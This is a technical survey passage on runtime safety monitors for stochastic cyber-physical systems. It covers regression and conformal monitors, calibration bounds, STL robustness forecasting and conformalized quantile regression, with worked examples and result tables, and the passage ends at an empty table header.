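Skurka and colleagues don't state the inputs, labels or loss of their regression monitor. The scikit-learn regressor they used fits a linear function and uses squared error by default, so the monitor was probably linear unless they added combinations of reports as inputs. Each training run covers both the observations and the horizon, so the natural label is the run's own outcome. The results fit these inferences. On the small airport, the regressor's average output matches the share of runs that end in a violation, as expected from a least-squares fit, whereas with absolute error most outputs would have been close to zero.

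If the monitor was a least-squares fit, the published averages also show how much of the risk it captured. For such a fit, and for the ideal monitor, the gap between the average output on unsafe runs and on safe runs is proportional to the variance of the outputs. The ratio of the two gaps is therefore the share of the variance in the true risk that the regressor reproduced:

| Benchmark | Gap, ideal monitor | Gap, regression | Share captured |
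|---|---|---|---|
| Small airport | 0.111 | 0.087 | 78% |
| Coarse small airport | 0.120 | 0.074 | 62% |
| Coarse snakes and ladders | 0.268 | 0.071 | 26% |

The risk in snakes and ladders is hard to approximate with a linear function. It stays near zero over much of the board, where a player has almost no chance of reaching the final square within five moves, and then rises steeply closer to that square.

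A linear fit would also explain why Skurka and colleagues found the regressor's curves "overly smooth". The false positive curve drops wherever many outputs lie close together, so an ideal monitor whose outputs cluster around a few values has a curve with steps. A linear fit outputs a weighted sum of fifteen reports, which takes many closely spaced values, so its curve slopes gradually.

None of this is related to deterministic dynamics. This also weakens the general conclusion that model-free monitors lack accuracy, because the experiment tested only one regressor, probably linear, and one conformal monitor built for other systems. Boosted decision trees or a small neural network, trained with squared error on the same runs, would have made a much stronger test.

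### One outcome or many

The outcome of a single run, 0 or 1, is a very noisy label for a state with a 0.3 risk of violation. An engineer with a simulator can instead restart it from that state many times and use the share of runs that end in a violation as the label. The 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues describes two ways to obtain such probabilities for stochastic systems. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm calculate them precisely, but they handle only a restricted class of systems and scale badly. Statistical model checking estimates them from sampled runs, with some error.

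With 50 runs and a true risk of 0.3, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

so estimates between about 0.17 and 0.43 are unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. For a risk of 0.01, 50 runs contain no violation at all 60 per cent of the time, and the label is then 0.

Less noisy labels do not necessarily make a better monitor. Restarting from one state estimates the risk of that state, but the monitor must estimate the average risk over all the states that could have produced its observations. After the landing plane's reports R, R, M, the vehicle was either at M, where the risk was 0.5, or at R, where it was 0.05, and the average was 0.32. Single outcomes vary around 0.32 with a variance of 0.218. Labels based on 50 restarts still have a variance of 0.052, because each label estimates the risk at only one of the two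 positions.

With the small airport's 15 observations and 25-step horizon, one example with 50 restarts takes as many simulated steps as 31 new runs. The average of 31 single outcomes has a variance of only 0.007, so new runs are usually a better use of simulation time when training a monitor that sees only part of the state. Repeated simulation is more useful for testing, since one outcome can't show whether an estimate of 0.3 was right.

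### A conformal interval covers the outcome

A conformal interval around the estimated risk should not be read as a margin of error. In the two-type example, type B makes up 10 per cent of approaches, and a regressor could return the exact risks, 0 in type A and 0.3 in type B. Its absolute errors would equal the classifier's scores, so the threshold for 95 per cent coverage would again be 0.3.

The interval in type B runs from 0 to 0.6. It excludes 1, the value that represents a violation, so it does not contain the outcome of any unsafe run. It contains the true risk only because the regressor's estimate was already correct.

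The problem is plainer with a bad regressor that returns 0 on every approach. Its error is 0 in 97 per cent of cases, so the 95 per cent threshold is 0 and every interval is the single point 0. These intervals cover 97 per cent of outcomes, so the coverage guarantee holds, but they miss the true risk on every type B approach. A pilot who took their zero width as a sign of precision would be misled.

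### What can be guaranteed about a probability

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that intervals guaranteed to cover the risk itself, with no assumptions about the system, have to be wide. The theorem applies when no input ever repeats exactly, as with continuous sensor readings. Any method whose intervals contain the true risk in 95 per cent of cases, for every possible distribution, must then also cover the 0/1 outcome in 95 per cent of cases.

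Two very different systems can produce the same kind of data. In one, every approach has a risk of 0.3. In the other, the exact readings determine the outcome, and 30 per cent of approaches end in a violation, but the pattern is too intricate to see. If no reading occurs twice, the two systems cannot be distinguished using any finite data set. The true risks in the second system are all 0 or 1, so an interval that is valid for both systems must usually extend to 0 or 1.

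Barber also calculated how wide the intervals must be. If the risk is the same number $t$ everywhere, with $t$ no more than one half and larger than the tolerated error rate $\alpha$, their average length is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2t}.$$

For a risk of 0.3 and 95 per cent coverage, that is about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula does not include the sample size, so more runs would not help. For a risk of 0.01, a different case of the formula applies and gives 0.1, which is ten times the risk.

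The problem disappears when there are few possible inputs. If the reports R, R, M occur in 1,000 runs and 320 of those runs end in a violation, an ordinary confidence interval for the probability of a violation is 0.32 plus or minus 0.03. A follow-up, *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), considers discrete inputs, continuous inputs and the cases in between. Strings of fifteen reports are an in-between case, because most of the 14 million possible strings would never appear in 40,000 runs.

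The other option is to make assumptions. For example, an engineer who assumes that similar readings have similar risks can pool them. The interval model of Skurka and colleagues relies on a much stronger assumption, that the states and possible transitions are known. Runs with different observations can then contribute to the same transition probabilities, so the model's risk intervals can shrink as data accumulate. A regression monitor without such knowledge needs a weaker guarantee.

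#### Calibration

A monitor is calibrated if, for each value it returns, that share of cases ends in a violation. For example, 30 per cent of the approaches it rates 0.3 should end in one. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that a monitor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts cases into groups and returns each group's average risk. The finest possible groups give the ideal monitor. With a single group, the monitor returns 0.03 on every approach in the two-type example, so it is perfectly calibrated but gives the pilot no information about the driver.

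Calibration without assumptions is possible, but not by every method. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two popular corrections, pass a model's output through a smooth curve that sends different outputs to different values. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Histogram binning can. It divides the outputs into $B$ bins and replaces each output by the share of violations among the calibration examples in its bin. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every bin's estimate is within

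$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(3B/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N}$$

of that bin's true average risk, where $N$ is the number of calibration examples in the bin and $\hat V$ is the variance of their outcomes. With ten bins, 1,000 examples in each and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the margin for a risk of 0.3 is about 0.07. With 10,000 examples in each it is about 0.02. For a risk of 0.01 and 1,000 examples the margin is 0.03, so the bound can't distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 4 per cent.

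The guarantee depends on the mix of cases staying the same. If type B doubles from 10 to 20 per cent of approaches, the monitor that always returned 0.03 should now return 0.06. Gupta and colleagues show how to correct for such a change by weighting the calibration examples, if the engineer knows or can estimate how much more common each type of case has become. The correction also requires the risk of each type to stay the same.

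### A monitor that predicts the chance of safety

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, built a calibrated monitor for systems steered by camera images. They tested it in simulation on a racing car that should stay on the track and a cart that should keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. From a short sequence of images, the monitor estimates the probability that the system will be safe $k$ steps later. This differs slightly from one minus the risk, because a car that leaves the track and returns before step $k$ counts as safe.

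The researchers compared two designs. A monolithic predictor maps images directly to a probability. In one version, a network compresses each image into 32 numbers and a recurrent network processes the sequence. A composite predictor first forecasts a future image, then uses a separate classifier to label that image safe or unsafe. The monolithic design predicted labels better at long horizons, which surprised the researchers.

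They then corrected the outputs on held-out data, choosing among seven calibration methods. The best were isotonic regression for the car and a close relative of it for the pole. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function and so can give different outputs the same value, which takes it outside the impossibility result of Gupta and colleagues. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, for a monolithic predictor:

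| Task and horizon | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 20 steps | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Racing car, 100 steps | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Racing car, 200 steps | 0.251 | 0.018 |
| Cart and pole, 27 steps | 0.160 | 0.007 |

Without correction, the predictor became badly overconfident as the prediction horizon grew. After correction, its probabilities were accurate on average even 200 steps ahead. Mao and colleagues conclude that for highly uncertain systems, estimating the probability of safety is better than labeling them safe or unsafe.

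#### The conformal error bound

The last step attaches an error bound to each probability. The researchers sort the validation examples by predicted probability and divide them into equal-sized bins. From each bin they repeatedly draw a random sample with replacement and measure the gap between the sample's average prediction and its actual share of safe cases. The conformal quantile of these gaps is the bin's error bound.

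For a target of 95 per cent, the bounds covered the errors on test data 97.7 per cent of the time for the car and 95.9 per cent for the pole. The average bound was 0.092 for the car and 0.041 for the pole. The car's bounds differed greatly between designs, averaging about 0.016 for the monolithic predictors and about 0.25 for the composite ones. An error bound of 0.25 is too wide to be much help when the predicted chance is, for example, 0.7.

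The bound applies to the average of a bin, although Mao and colleagues write that the resulting interval contains the true probability of safety. If a bin held type A and type B approaches in the usual proportions and the monitor gave them all a 0.97 chance of safety, the bin's error would be zero, but the monitor would be wrong by 0.27 on every type B approach. The repeated samples also all come from one fixed validation set, so the formal guarantee covers only another sample from that set. Only the test results show that the bounds held on other data.

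A more practical problem is that the training and test sets were resampled so that half the cases were unsafe. If violations really make up 3 per cent of cases, resampling multiplies the odds of a violation by about 32, and a perfect regressor would give type B a violation probability of 0.93 instead of 0.3. An engineer who knows the true share of unsafe cases can correct for this. Without that correction, the probabilities in the table are accurate only where safe and unsafe cases are equally common.

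In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) extended the method to small physical racing cars and newer network designs. This time the composite predictors beat the monolithic ones at long horizons. The researchers also adapted the safety classifier to forecast images, which drift away from real ones as errors accumulate. The adaptation required no new labels and substantially reduced the number of unsafe cases classified as safe.

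A composite predictor can still be wrong when the future is random. The 2023 forecasters minimise squared error, so when several futures are possible, their forecasts tend towards the average. If the vehicle by the runway will either stay put or cross completely before the plane arrives, its average position is in the middle of the runway. A classifier given only this forecast would label it unsafe, even though both possible outcomes are safe.

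## Predicting the trajectory and bounding the prediction error

A monitor can forecast the system's trajectory, calculate the robustness of the forecast, and then allow for how wrong such forecasts tend to be. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) designed such a monitor for stochastic systems (STL stands for signal temporal logic). They describe a system only as an unknown probability distribution over whole trajectories, which covers both stochastic dynamics and deterministic dynamics with a random starting state.

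At time $t$ the monitor has observed the states so far, and a predictor forecasts the next $H$ states, which are enough to decide whether the run meets the requirement. In the experiments the predictor is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The observed and forecast states together form a complete trajectory $\hat x$, and the monitor can calculate its robustness $\rho(\hat x)$. Training the predictor doesn't involve the requirement, so an engineer who changes the requirement only has to recalibrate, whereas a network that predicts safe-or-unsafe labels would have to be retrained on new labels.

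### Bounding the error in robustness

The direct version of the method calibrates the error in the forecast robustness. For each calibration run $i$, the score is

$$R^{(i)} = \rho(\hat x^{(i)}) - \rho(x^{(i)}),$$

the forecast robustness minus the true one. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. Only optimistic errors are dangerous, so the score keeps its sign, and overly gloomy forecasts do not widen the margin. With $K$ calibration runs and a tolerated error rate $\delta$, the threshold $C$ is the score in position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, and

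$$\Pr\big(\rho(X) \ge \rho(\hat x) - C\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

A run passes the check if its forecast robustness exceeds $C$. Otherwise the monitor raises an alarm.

Each calibration example is an entire run, drawn independently of the others, and contributes one score. The states within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method never treats them as separate examples. This avoids the problem with the sliding windows in the 2021 monitor, but 200 runs give only 200 scores, however long the runs are. The calibration is also for a check at one fixed time, so a monitor that repeats the check throughout a run needs a threshold for each time, and the chance that at least one check fails can be well above $\delta$.

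Lindemann and colleagues state their result as follows: if $\rho(\hat x) > C$, the system satisfies the requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is easy to misread as a statement about the run in progress. They note in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, and the proof supports only a weaker claim:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\hat x) > C \text{ and the run violates the requirement}\big) \le \delta .$$

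With $\delta$ = 0.05, at most 50 runs in 1,000 pass the check and then violate the requirement. If only 100 of the 1,000 pass, half of those could still violate it. If only 3 per cent of all runs violate it, the monitor could miss them all, as the label-predicting monitor did in the two-type example.

### Bounding the error at every step

The indirect version puts a region around each forecast state. For every future step $\tau$, it computes the distance between the true and forecast states in each of the $K$ calibration runs, sorts these distances in ascending order, and uses the one in position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta/H) \rceil$ as the radius $C_\tau$. Each of the $H$ regions misses the true state with probability at most $\delta/H$, so the probability that at least one of them misses is at most $\delta$.

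The monitor then calculates the worst robustness that is possible inside the regions. For a minimum distance this is simple, because moving the vehicle by $C_\tau$ metres changes its distance from the plane by at most $C_\tau$ metres. Here is an invented forecast with a 5-metre requirement:

| Future step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast distance (m) | 9 | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Forecast margin (m) | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
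| Radius $C_\tau$ (m) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Worst margin (m) | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The lowest of the worst margins is 0.5 metres, so the run passes. The table also shows that step 3 is the critical step, which the direct version can't show because it gives only a single number.

Covering many steps at once requires many calibration runs. With $\delta$ = 0.05 and 200 steps, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.00025, so a finite radius requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct version. Even with the 5,680 calibration runs that Lindemann and colleagues used in their aircraft study, the radius at each step would be the largest of the 5,680 errors at that step.

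Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, largely avoid this problem. They divide the error at each step by the largest error seen at that step in a separate set of runs, and use the largest of these ratios as the score for the whole run. One threshold then covers all the steps, so 19 runs are again enough for 95 per cent. In a second variant, they score errors in the margins instead of errors in the states. This gives tighter bounds and is faster at runtime because the monitor no longer has to search each region for the worst state. For a swarm of five simulated drones, the runtime calculation took 0.09 seconds on average with the second variant and 3.1 seconds with the first.

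### An aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that automatically pulls up to avoid the ground. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. The only random quantities were ten starting conditions, including airspeed, roll and altitude. The LSTM received only the altitude history.

The second study used a driving simulator in which a car has to keep to its lane through a long 180-degree left turn. The starting position was random, and the simulator added random noise to the control signal, so the dynamics were stochastic. One neural-network controller imitated an expert, and the other was based on a control barrier function, which is meant to keep the car inside a safe region. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre. A second requirement was that, after drifting more than 1.25 from the centre,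 it return within 5 seconds and stay back for another 5. With 200 calibration runs per controller, the indirect version could have covered no more than ten steps, so the researchers used only the direct one.

Each test had 100 runs and a 95 per cent target:

| Test | Runs with error within the bound | Runs that passed and then violated |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, direct | 96 | 0 |
| F-16, indirect | not reported | 0 |
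| Imitation controller, lane limit | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, lane limit | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, recovery | 92 | 2 |

The guarantee held with both random and deterministic dynamics. The figure of 92 is within the range expected by chance. However, a monitor that never let a run pass would have all zeros in the last column, and the counts do not include false alarms. On the F-16, the indirect version gave visibly lower robustness bounds than the direct one.

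### A vehicle that turns left or right

The noise in the driving tests scattered the car around one path, which suits a method that forecasts a single path. Randomness is harder to handle when it can lead the system along very different paths.

Suppose a vehicle turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, and nothing beforehand reveals which. It must stay at least 5 metres from a robot standing in the left-hand street. A left turn brings it to within 2 metres of the robot, for a robustness of −3 metres, while a right turn keeps it at least 20 metres away, for a robustness of 15 metres. A predictor trained with squared error, like the forecasters of Mao and colleagues, returns the average path, which here runs straight ahead and passes 11 metres from the robot. The forecast robustness is therefore 6 metres, which neither turn produces.

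If the vehicle moves 2 metres sideways per step, it is 10 metres from the forecast position five steps after the turn, whichever way it went. The indirect version therefore needs a region with a radius of 10 metres, and the vehicle never enters most of it. A predictor that always forecast a left turn would be exact half the time and 20 metres off the other half. Two small regions, one around each path, would give the same coverage, but a method with one forecast and one radius can't produce them.

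The direct version does better if every run involves this junction. The score is 9 for a left turn and −9 for a right turn, so $C$ is 9 and the lower bound is 6 − 9 = −3 metres, exactly the robustness of the worse future. The trouble starts when calibration mixes the junction with ordinary roads, where forecasts are off by at most half a metre:

- If junctions make up 20 per cent of runs, left turns make up 10 per cent, which is more than the tolerated 5. The threshold is 9 metres everywhere, and on an ordinary road the monitor raises an alarm unless the forecast robustness is above 9 metres, when half a metre would have been enough.
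- If junctions make up 8 per cent of runs, left turns make up only 4 per cent, and the threshold drops to half a metre or less. At the junction, the forecast of 6 metres passes easily. The monitor misses every left turn, with a coverage of 96 per cent.

Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest $\delta$ at which a run still passes, to get the tightest bound on the probability of failure. This $\delta$ is roughly the share of calibration runs whose forecasts were too optimistic by at least the robustness forecast for the present run. In the second case it would be about 4 per cent at the junction, where the risk is 50 per cent. Like a p-value, it depends on how the present run compares with all the others, most of which involve no junction.

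As in the two-type example, a vehicle with a hidden program would cause the same problem as a random driver. The method doesn't strictly need the exact states that Lindemann and colleagues assume. In the direct version, the forecast can be any function of noisy sensor readings, as long as the calibration runs include the true robustness. An engineer could therefore have run it on the airport benchmarks of Skurka and colleagues, although it would have returned bounds on robustness rather than estimates of risk.

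### When deployment differs from calibration

Engineers usually calibrate on simulated runs, and the real system behaves at least slightly differently. Two later versions of the trajectory monitor allow for this difference. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents the first, which Zhao and colleagues extended to groups of robots in 2025. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, covers the original monitor and both later versions.

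Both assume a known limit $\epsilon$ on the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most $\epsilon$, coverage can fall by at most $\epsilon$, so the monitor aims that much higher on the calibration data. The threshold becomes the score in position

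$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil .$$

In a small example, the researchers added random noise to the altitude of one F-16 flight and made the noise slightly larger in deployment. With 2,000 calibration runs, an 80 per cent target and $\epsilon$ = 0.142, the position rises from 1,601 to 1,885. Of the direct versions, only the corrected one reached 80 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated a swarm of drones flying between 14 obstacles, with a reference speed of 6 during calibration and 5.9 in deployment. Coverage for the uncorrected direct version again fell short of the 80 per cent target, while coverage for the corrected one was centred above it. The indirect variants exceeded the target even without the correction because they were already conservative. In a separate test with a 70 per cent target and three different predictors, the corrected indirect variants covered all 100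 test runs with each predictor. The predictor with the largest errors, a transformer, gave the loosest bounds.

When $\epsilon$ reaches $\delta$, the corrected threshold becomes infinite and every run triggers an alarm. A speed change of less than 2 per cent gave an estimated $\epsilon$ of 0.172 for a single drone, so in that case no coverage target of 83 per cent or more would be possible. The estimate required 500 runs from the deployment distribution, and an engineer who had those runs could calibrate on them directly. Without them, $\epsilon$ is a guess, and Zhao and colleagues accept that in practice the designer chooses it as a safety setting.

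### Adjusting the threshold during the run

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the distribution. It watches its own errors and adjusts. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used it in a monitor that forecasts robustness over five steps. After those five steps, the true robustness is known, and the monitor updates its working error rate:

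$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 if it didn't (a success). The researchers set $\delta$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.005, so a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out at one miss for every nine successes, which is the 10 per cent target.

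The guarantee covers only the average over time, and it tightens slowly. After $T$ steps, average coverage is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{\delta + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

which is about 80 per cent after 200 steps and 89 per cent after 2,000. The misses may all fall in the most dangerous part of the run, such as a sharp corner. Since the monitor has to miss before it can correct itself, this is weak protection against an accident that happens once.

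Lin and colleagues therefore combined the adjustment with further training. The monitor stores cases with large forecast errors. The researchers cluster these cases and train a new predictor for each cluster. At runtime, the monitor picks the predictor whose training data most resemble the current situation.

They tested it on a simulated model car in a hallway and a simulated race car in traffic. In unfamiliar conditions, the model car lost five of its 21 laser range readings or received noisy ones, and the race car met up to five other cars instead of one. Recall is the share of violations with an alarm, or one minus the false negative rate, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Both are in per cent:

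| Monitor | Readings missing: recall, precision | Noisy readings: recall, precision | Five other cars: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 48, 100 | 79, 97 | 82, 71 |
| Fixed conformal threshold | 56, 85 | 90, 79 | 90, 67 |
| Adaptive threshold | 56, 92 | 96, 61 | 97, 54 |
| Adaptive, with new predictors | 94, 76 | 98, 79 | 98, 59 |

With noisy readings and extra traffic, the adaptive threshold caught nearly all the violations but gave many more false alarms. The new predictors removed some of those false alarms. With missing readings, adapting the threshold did not improve recall, and almost all the improvement came from better forecasts.

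The fixed threshold should have given 90 per cent coverage, but coverage fell to 64 per cent with five other cars. The robust correction wouldn't have been valid here, because it requires the distance between calibration and test scores to be below $\delta$, which was 0.1, and the estimated distance was above 0.1 in every setting, even the familiar ones. The estimates for the race car are rough, because only about ten runs (15 per cent of 67) were available for calibration.

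### Calibrating on the long-run distribution

For machines that run for months in much the same way, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, use the system's long-run distribution, or invariant measure. If the state has this distribution now, it will have the same distribution at every later step. They draw independent states from the invariant measure, simulate one step from each, and calibrate on the one-step forecast errors. The resulting threshold $\hat q$ then has the target coverage at every time step, without any feedback from the run.

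Their test system is a simulated rotating process with a sudden push at one point of the cycle. The target was 97.5 per cent, and they compared four sources of calibration data:

| Calibration states | Average coverage (%) | Standard deviation between repeats (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, from the long-run distribution | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| Independent, from states away from the push | 95.4 | 0.2 |
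| Consecutive, after the system has settled | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| Consecutive, from a short start-up phase | 81.5 | 13.7 |

The third row shows the effect of dependence when all the data come from one stretch of one run. The data have the right distribution, but the stretch may contain too many pushes or none, so coverage varies greatly between repeats.

To forecast several steps ahead, the method uses a limit $L$ on how much the predictor can stretch the distance between two states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds a new error, which is normally at most $\hat q$. After $k$ steps the radius is

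$$\hat q\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}),$$

and the whole path stays inside these regions with probability at least $1-k\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the one-step error rate. For five steps and $\alpha$ = 0.025 this is 87.5 per cent. The measured figure was 89.1 per cent, with an average radius of 0.39. Calibrating each of the five steps separately gave nearly the same figure for whole paths, 88.7 per cent, with an average radius of 2.33.

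The radius is small because pushes are rare enough to be left out. A push moves the state by 3 units, well beyond the one-step threshold of 0.125, but occurs in 2.2 per cent of steps, just below the tolerated 2.5 per cent. A push occurs within five steps in about 11 per cent of runs, almost exactly the share of paths that left the regions. Leaving pushes out may be fine for fault detection, one of the researchers' intended uses, because a push then stands out as abnormal, but a safety monitor may need a band that covers them.

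The assumption of a settled system also rules out many uses, such as monitoring a landing, which is a single manoeuvre with no long-run distribution. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues point out that a new control policy can change the distribution, which would invalidate the calibration.

### A monitor for test flights

The flight-test monitor of Feldman and colleagues also depends on simulations that match reality. The researchers draw random aircraft parameters from a plausible range, which can be based on earlier flights, and simulate a rudder doublet, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other for a second each. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They keep drawing parameters until they have 50 unsafe runs, and they also save the safe runs.

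The monitor works in three stages:

1. **Prediction.** The forecast, 0.25 seconds ahead, is a linear function of the last three readings, each with six numbers. The researchers fit it to the safe runs by least squares.
2. **Classification.** The score of a forecast is its squared distance to the nearest forecast from an unsafe run minus its squared distance to the nearest one from a safe run. A low score means danger. For the unsafe runs, the researchers use the forecast made from readings taken 0.25 seconds before the failure.
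3. **Calibration.** They score each unsafe run against the others. For a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent, the alarm threshold is the score in position 46 of 50, and the monitor raises an alarm at or below it.

Because calibration uses only unsafe runs, the guarantee bounds the false negative rate itself, which the trajectory monitor's guarantee does not. Repeating the check throughout the flight can't weaken the guarantee, since extra checks can only add alarms. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest false negative rate that can be guaranteed is about 2 per cent.

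The miss rate is guaranteed only if the real aircraft's handling is another random draw from the simulated range. On a test flight, it may fall outside that range.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the training on ten datasets and tested each monitor on 500 runs. Three alternatives raised false alarms on more safe flights than their monitor did: applying the nearest-neighbour score to the raw readings without a forecast, replacing the forecast with a standard data-compression method, and watching only the current sideways acceleration. Their monitor outperformed every alternative except one, which used the forecast sideways acceleration as its score. That score requires a safety limit that engineers can write as a formula, whereas the nearest-neighbour score also works when a pilot or a slow structural analysis has to judge each run afterwards.

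## Predicting the range of outcomes with quantiles and generative models

A monitor can learn how widely the outcomes from the current state are spread, instead of giving a single forecast with an error band, which poorly describes a junction where a vehicle may turn either way. Neural predictive monitoring used two labels for deterministic systems, and its developers took this broader approach for systems with random dynamics.

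### Three labels for a bike station

*Neural Predictive Monitoring for Collective Adaptive Systems* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) describes a monitor that predicts when a bike-sharing station will run empty or fill up. Users arrive at random times, take a bike if there is one, ride for a random time and return it to another station. The monitor outputs one label per station. In the more realistic version, its input includes the number of bikes parked at each station but no information about the bikes in transit.

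When the network has very many bikes, the random fluctuations nearly cancel out, so a deterministic equation describes it well and two labels, safe and unsafe, are enough. To account for the randomness, the researchers simulated many runs from each state and computed a lower and an upper bound on the number of bikes over time. They labelled a state safe if both bounds met the requirement, unsafe if both violated it, and risky if only one did. Computing more bounds would allow more labels.

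A band of this kind can miss a lot of risk if its bounds are computed separately for each moment, as they usually are. Suppose a station is empty in 2 per cent of runs at any given moment, but the affected runs change over time, so 30 per cent of runs have an empty station at some point. The lower edge of a 95 per cent band leaves out the lowest 2.5 per cent of runs at each moment, so it never reaches zero. The state counts as safe, although the risk is 0.3.

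### Learning quantiles of the robustness

The quantitative monitor that Cairoli and colleagues presented later in 2022 avoids this problem. It uses the robustness of whole runs, so a run in which a station is empty at any moment counts as a violation. In the bike example, 30 per cent of runs have negative robustness, so the 5 per cent quantile, the value that 5 per cent of runs fall below, is also negative.

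To make the training data, the researchers draw random states, simulate 50 runs from each and compute the robustness of every run. Only two or three of the 50 runs fall below the 5 per cent quantile, so the runs from a single state give a rough estimate of it. A neural network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each combines the information from similar states. It takes the current state and returns estimates of the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles.

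The network learns them by minimising the pinball loss. For the quantile at level $a$, a predicted value $q$ and a true robustness $y$, this is

$$\ell_a(y,q) = a\,\max(y-q,\,0) + (1-a)\,\max(q-y,\,0).$$

When $a$ = 0.05 and a run has a robustness of 2 metres, a prediction of 1 metre is too low and gives a loss of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while a prediction of 3 metres is too high and gives a loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The loss for an overestimate is 19 times the loss for an underestimate of the same size, so the average loss is lowest when only one run in twenty falls below the prediction. When $a$ = 0.5, the two losses are equal, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is the median.

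At the junction described earlier, a left turn gives a robustness of −3 metres and a right turn gives 15 metres, each with probability one half. The best estimate of the 5 per cent quantile is −3 metres, the worse of the two outcomes, because it has the lowest average pinball loss. Its loss is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for −4 metres, 1.8 for 0 metres and 4.5 for the average-path forecast of 6 metres. The 95 per cent quantile is 15 metres, so a perfectly trained network returns the interval from −3 to 15 metres at the junction and a much narrower one on an ordinary road.

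The monitor labels a state safe if the whole interval is above zero, unsafe if it is all below zero, and risky if it contains zero. With exact quantiles, "safe" means a risk below 5 per cent and "unsafe" a risk above 95 per cent. A state with a risk of 6 per cent therefore gets the same "risky" label as one with a risk of 90 per cent.

A designer can choose other quantiles. The 2 per cent quantile, for example, is negative when the risk exceeds 0.02, the level at which the pilot in the earlier example should go around. One network can learn many quantiles at once, which would give a more precise estimate of the risk.

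### Correcting the interval

A trained network's quantiles are never exact, so Cairoli and colleagues correct them with conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019. For each calibration run, the nonconformity score is

$$E = \max\big(q_{\text{lo}} - y,\; y - q_{\text{hi}}\big),$$

where $q_{\text{lo}}$ and $q_{\text{hi}}$ are the ends of the predicted interval. The score is the distance by which the true robustness falls outside the interval, and it is negative if the robustness is inside. For an interval from 1 to 6 metres, a run with a robustness of 0.4 metres scores 0.6, and a run with 3 metres scores −2.

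For 90 per cent coverage, the threshold $\tau$ is the 90 per cent quantile of the scores, with the usual small-sample correction. The monitor moves both ends of every interval outwards by $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.3 metres, the interval from 1 to 6 metres becomes 0.7 to 6.3 metres. If the network's intervals are too wide, $\tau$ is negative and the monitor narrows them.

The correction adds the same amount everywhere, but the intervals can still differ in width because the network's own intervals do. The fixed-width error bands could not vary in this way, so the junction either widened the band on every road or was not reflected in it. With exact quantiles, every run at the junction has a score of 0. The threshold is then also 0, whether junctions make up 8 or 20 per cent of runs, and the interval at the junction remains −3 to 15 metres.

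### Results on stochastic systems

The researchers tested the monitor on four simulated systems:

- **Anaesthesia:** a controller doses a patient and random disturbances affect three drug levels. The levels have to stay within safe ranges for an hour. A second requirement is that one level fall below another at some point in the hour.
- **Heated tank:** pumps and a valve fail at random times. The liquid must neither overflow, run dry nor overheat.
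- **Heating:** two, four or eight rooms influence each other's temperature, and each has its own allowed range.
- **Genes:** two, four or six genes switch on and off at random, and their proteins suppress one another. Each protein count has to settle below a limit.

For the true label of each test state, they simulated 500 runs and took the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles. A prediction is correct if its label matches and uncertain if the monitor called a safe or unsafe state risky. The remaining predictions are wrong, and most of these are risky states that the monitor called safe. The coverage target was 90 per cent throughout. The robustness values are scaled to run from −1 to 1, and all columns except the widths are in per cent:

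| Requirement | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong | Coverage | Predicted width | True width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
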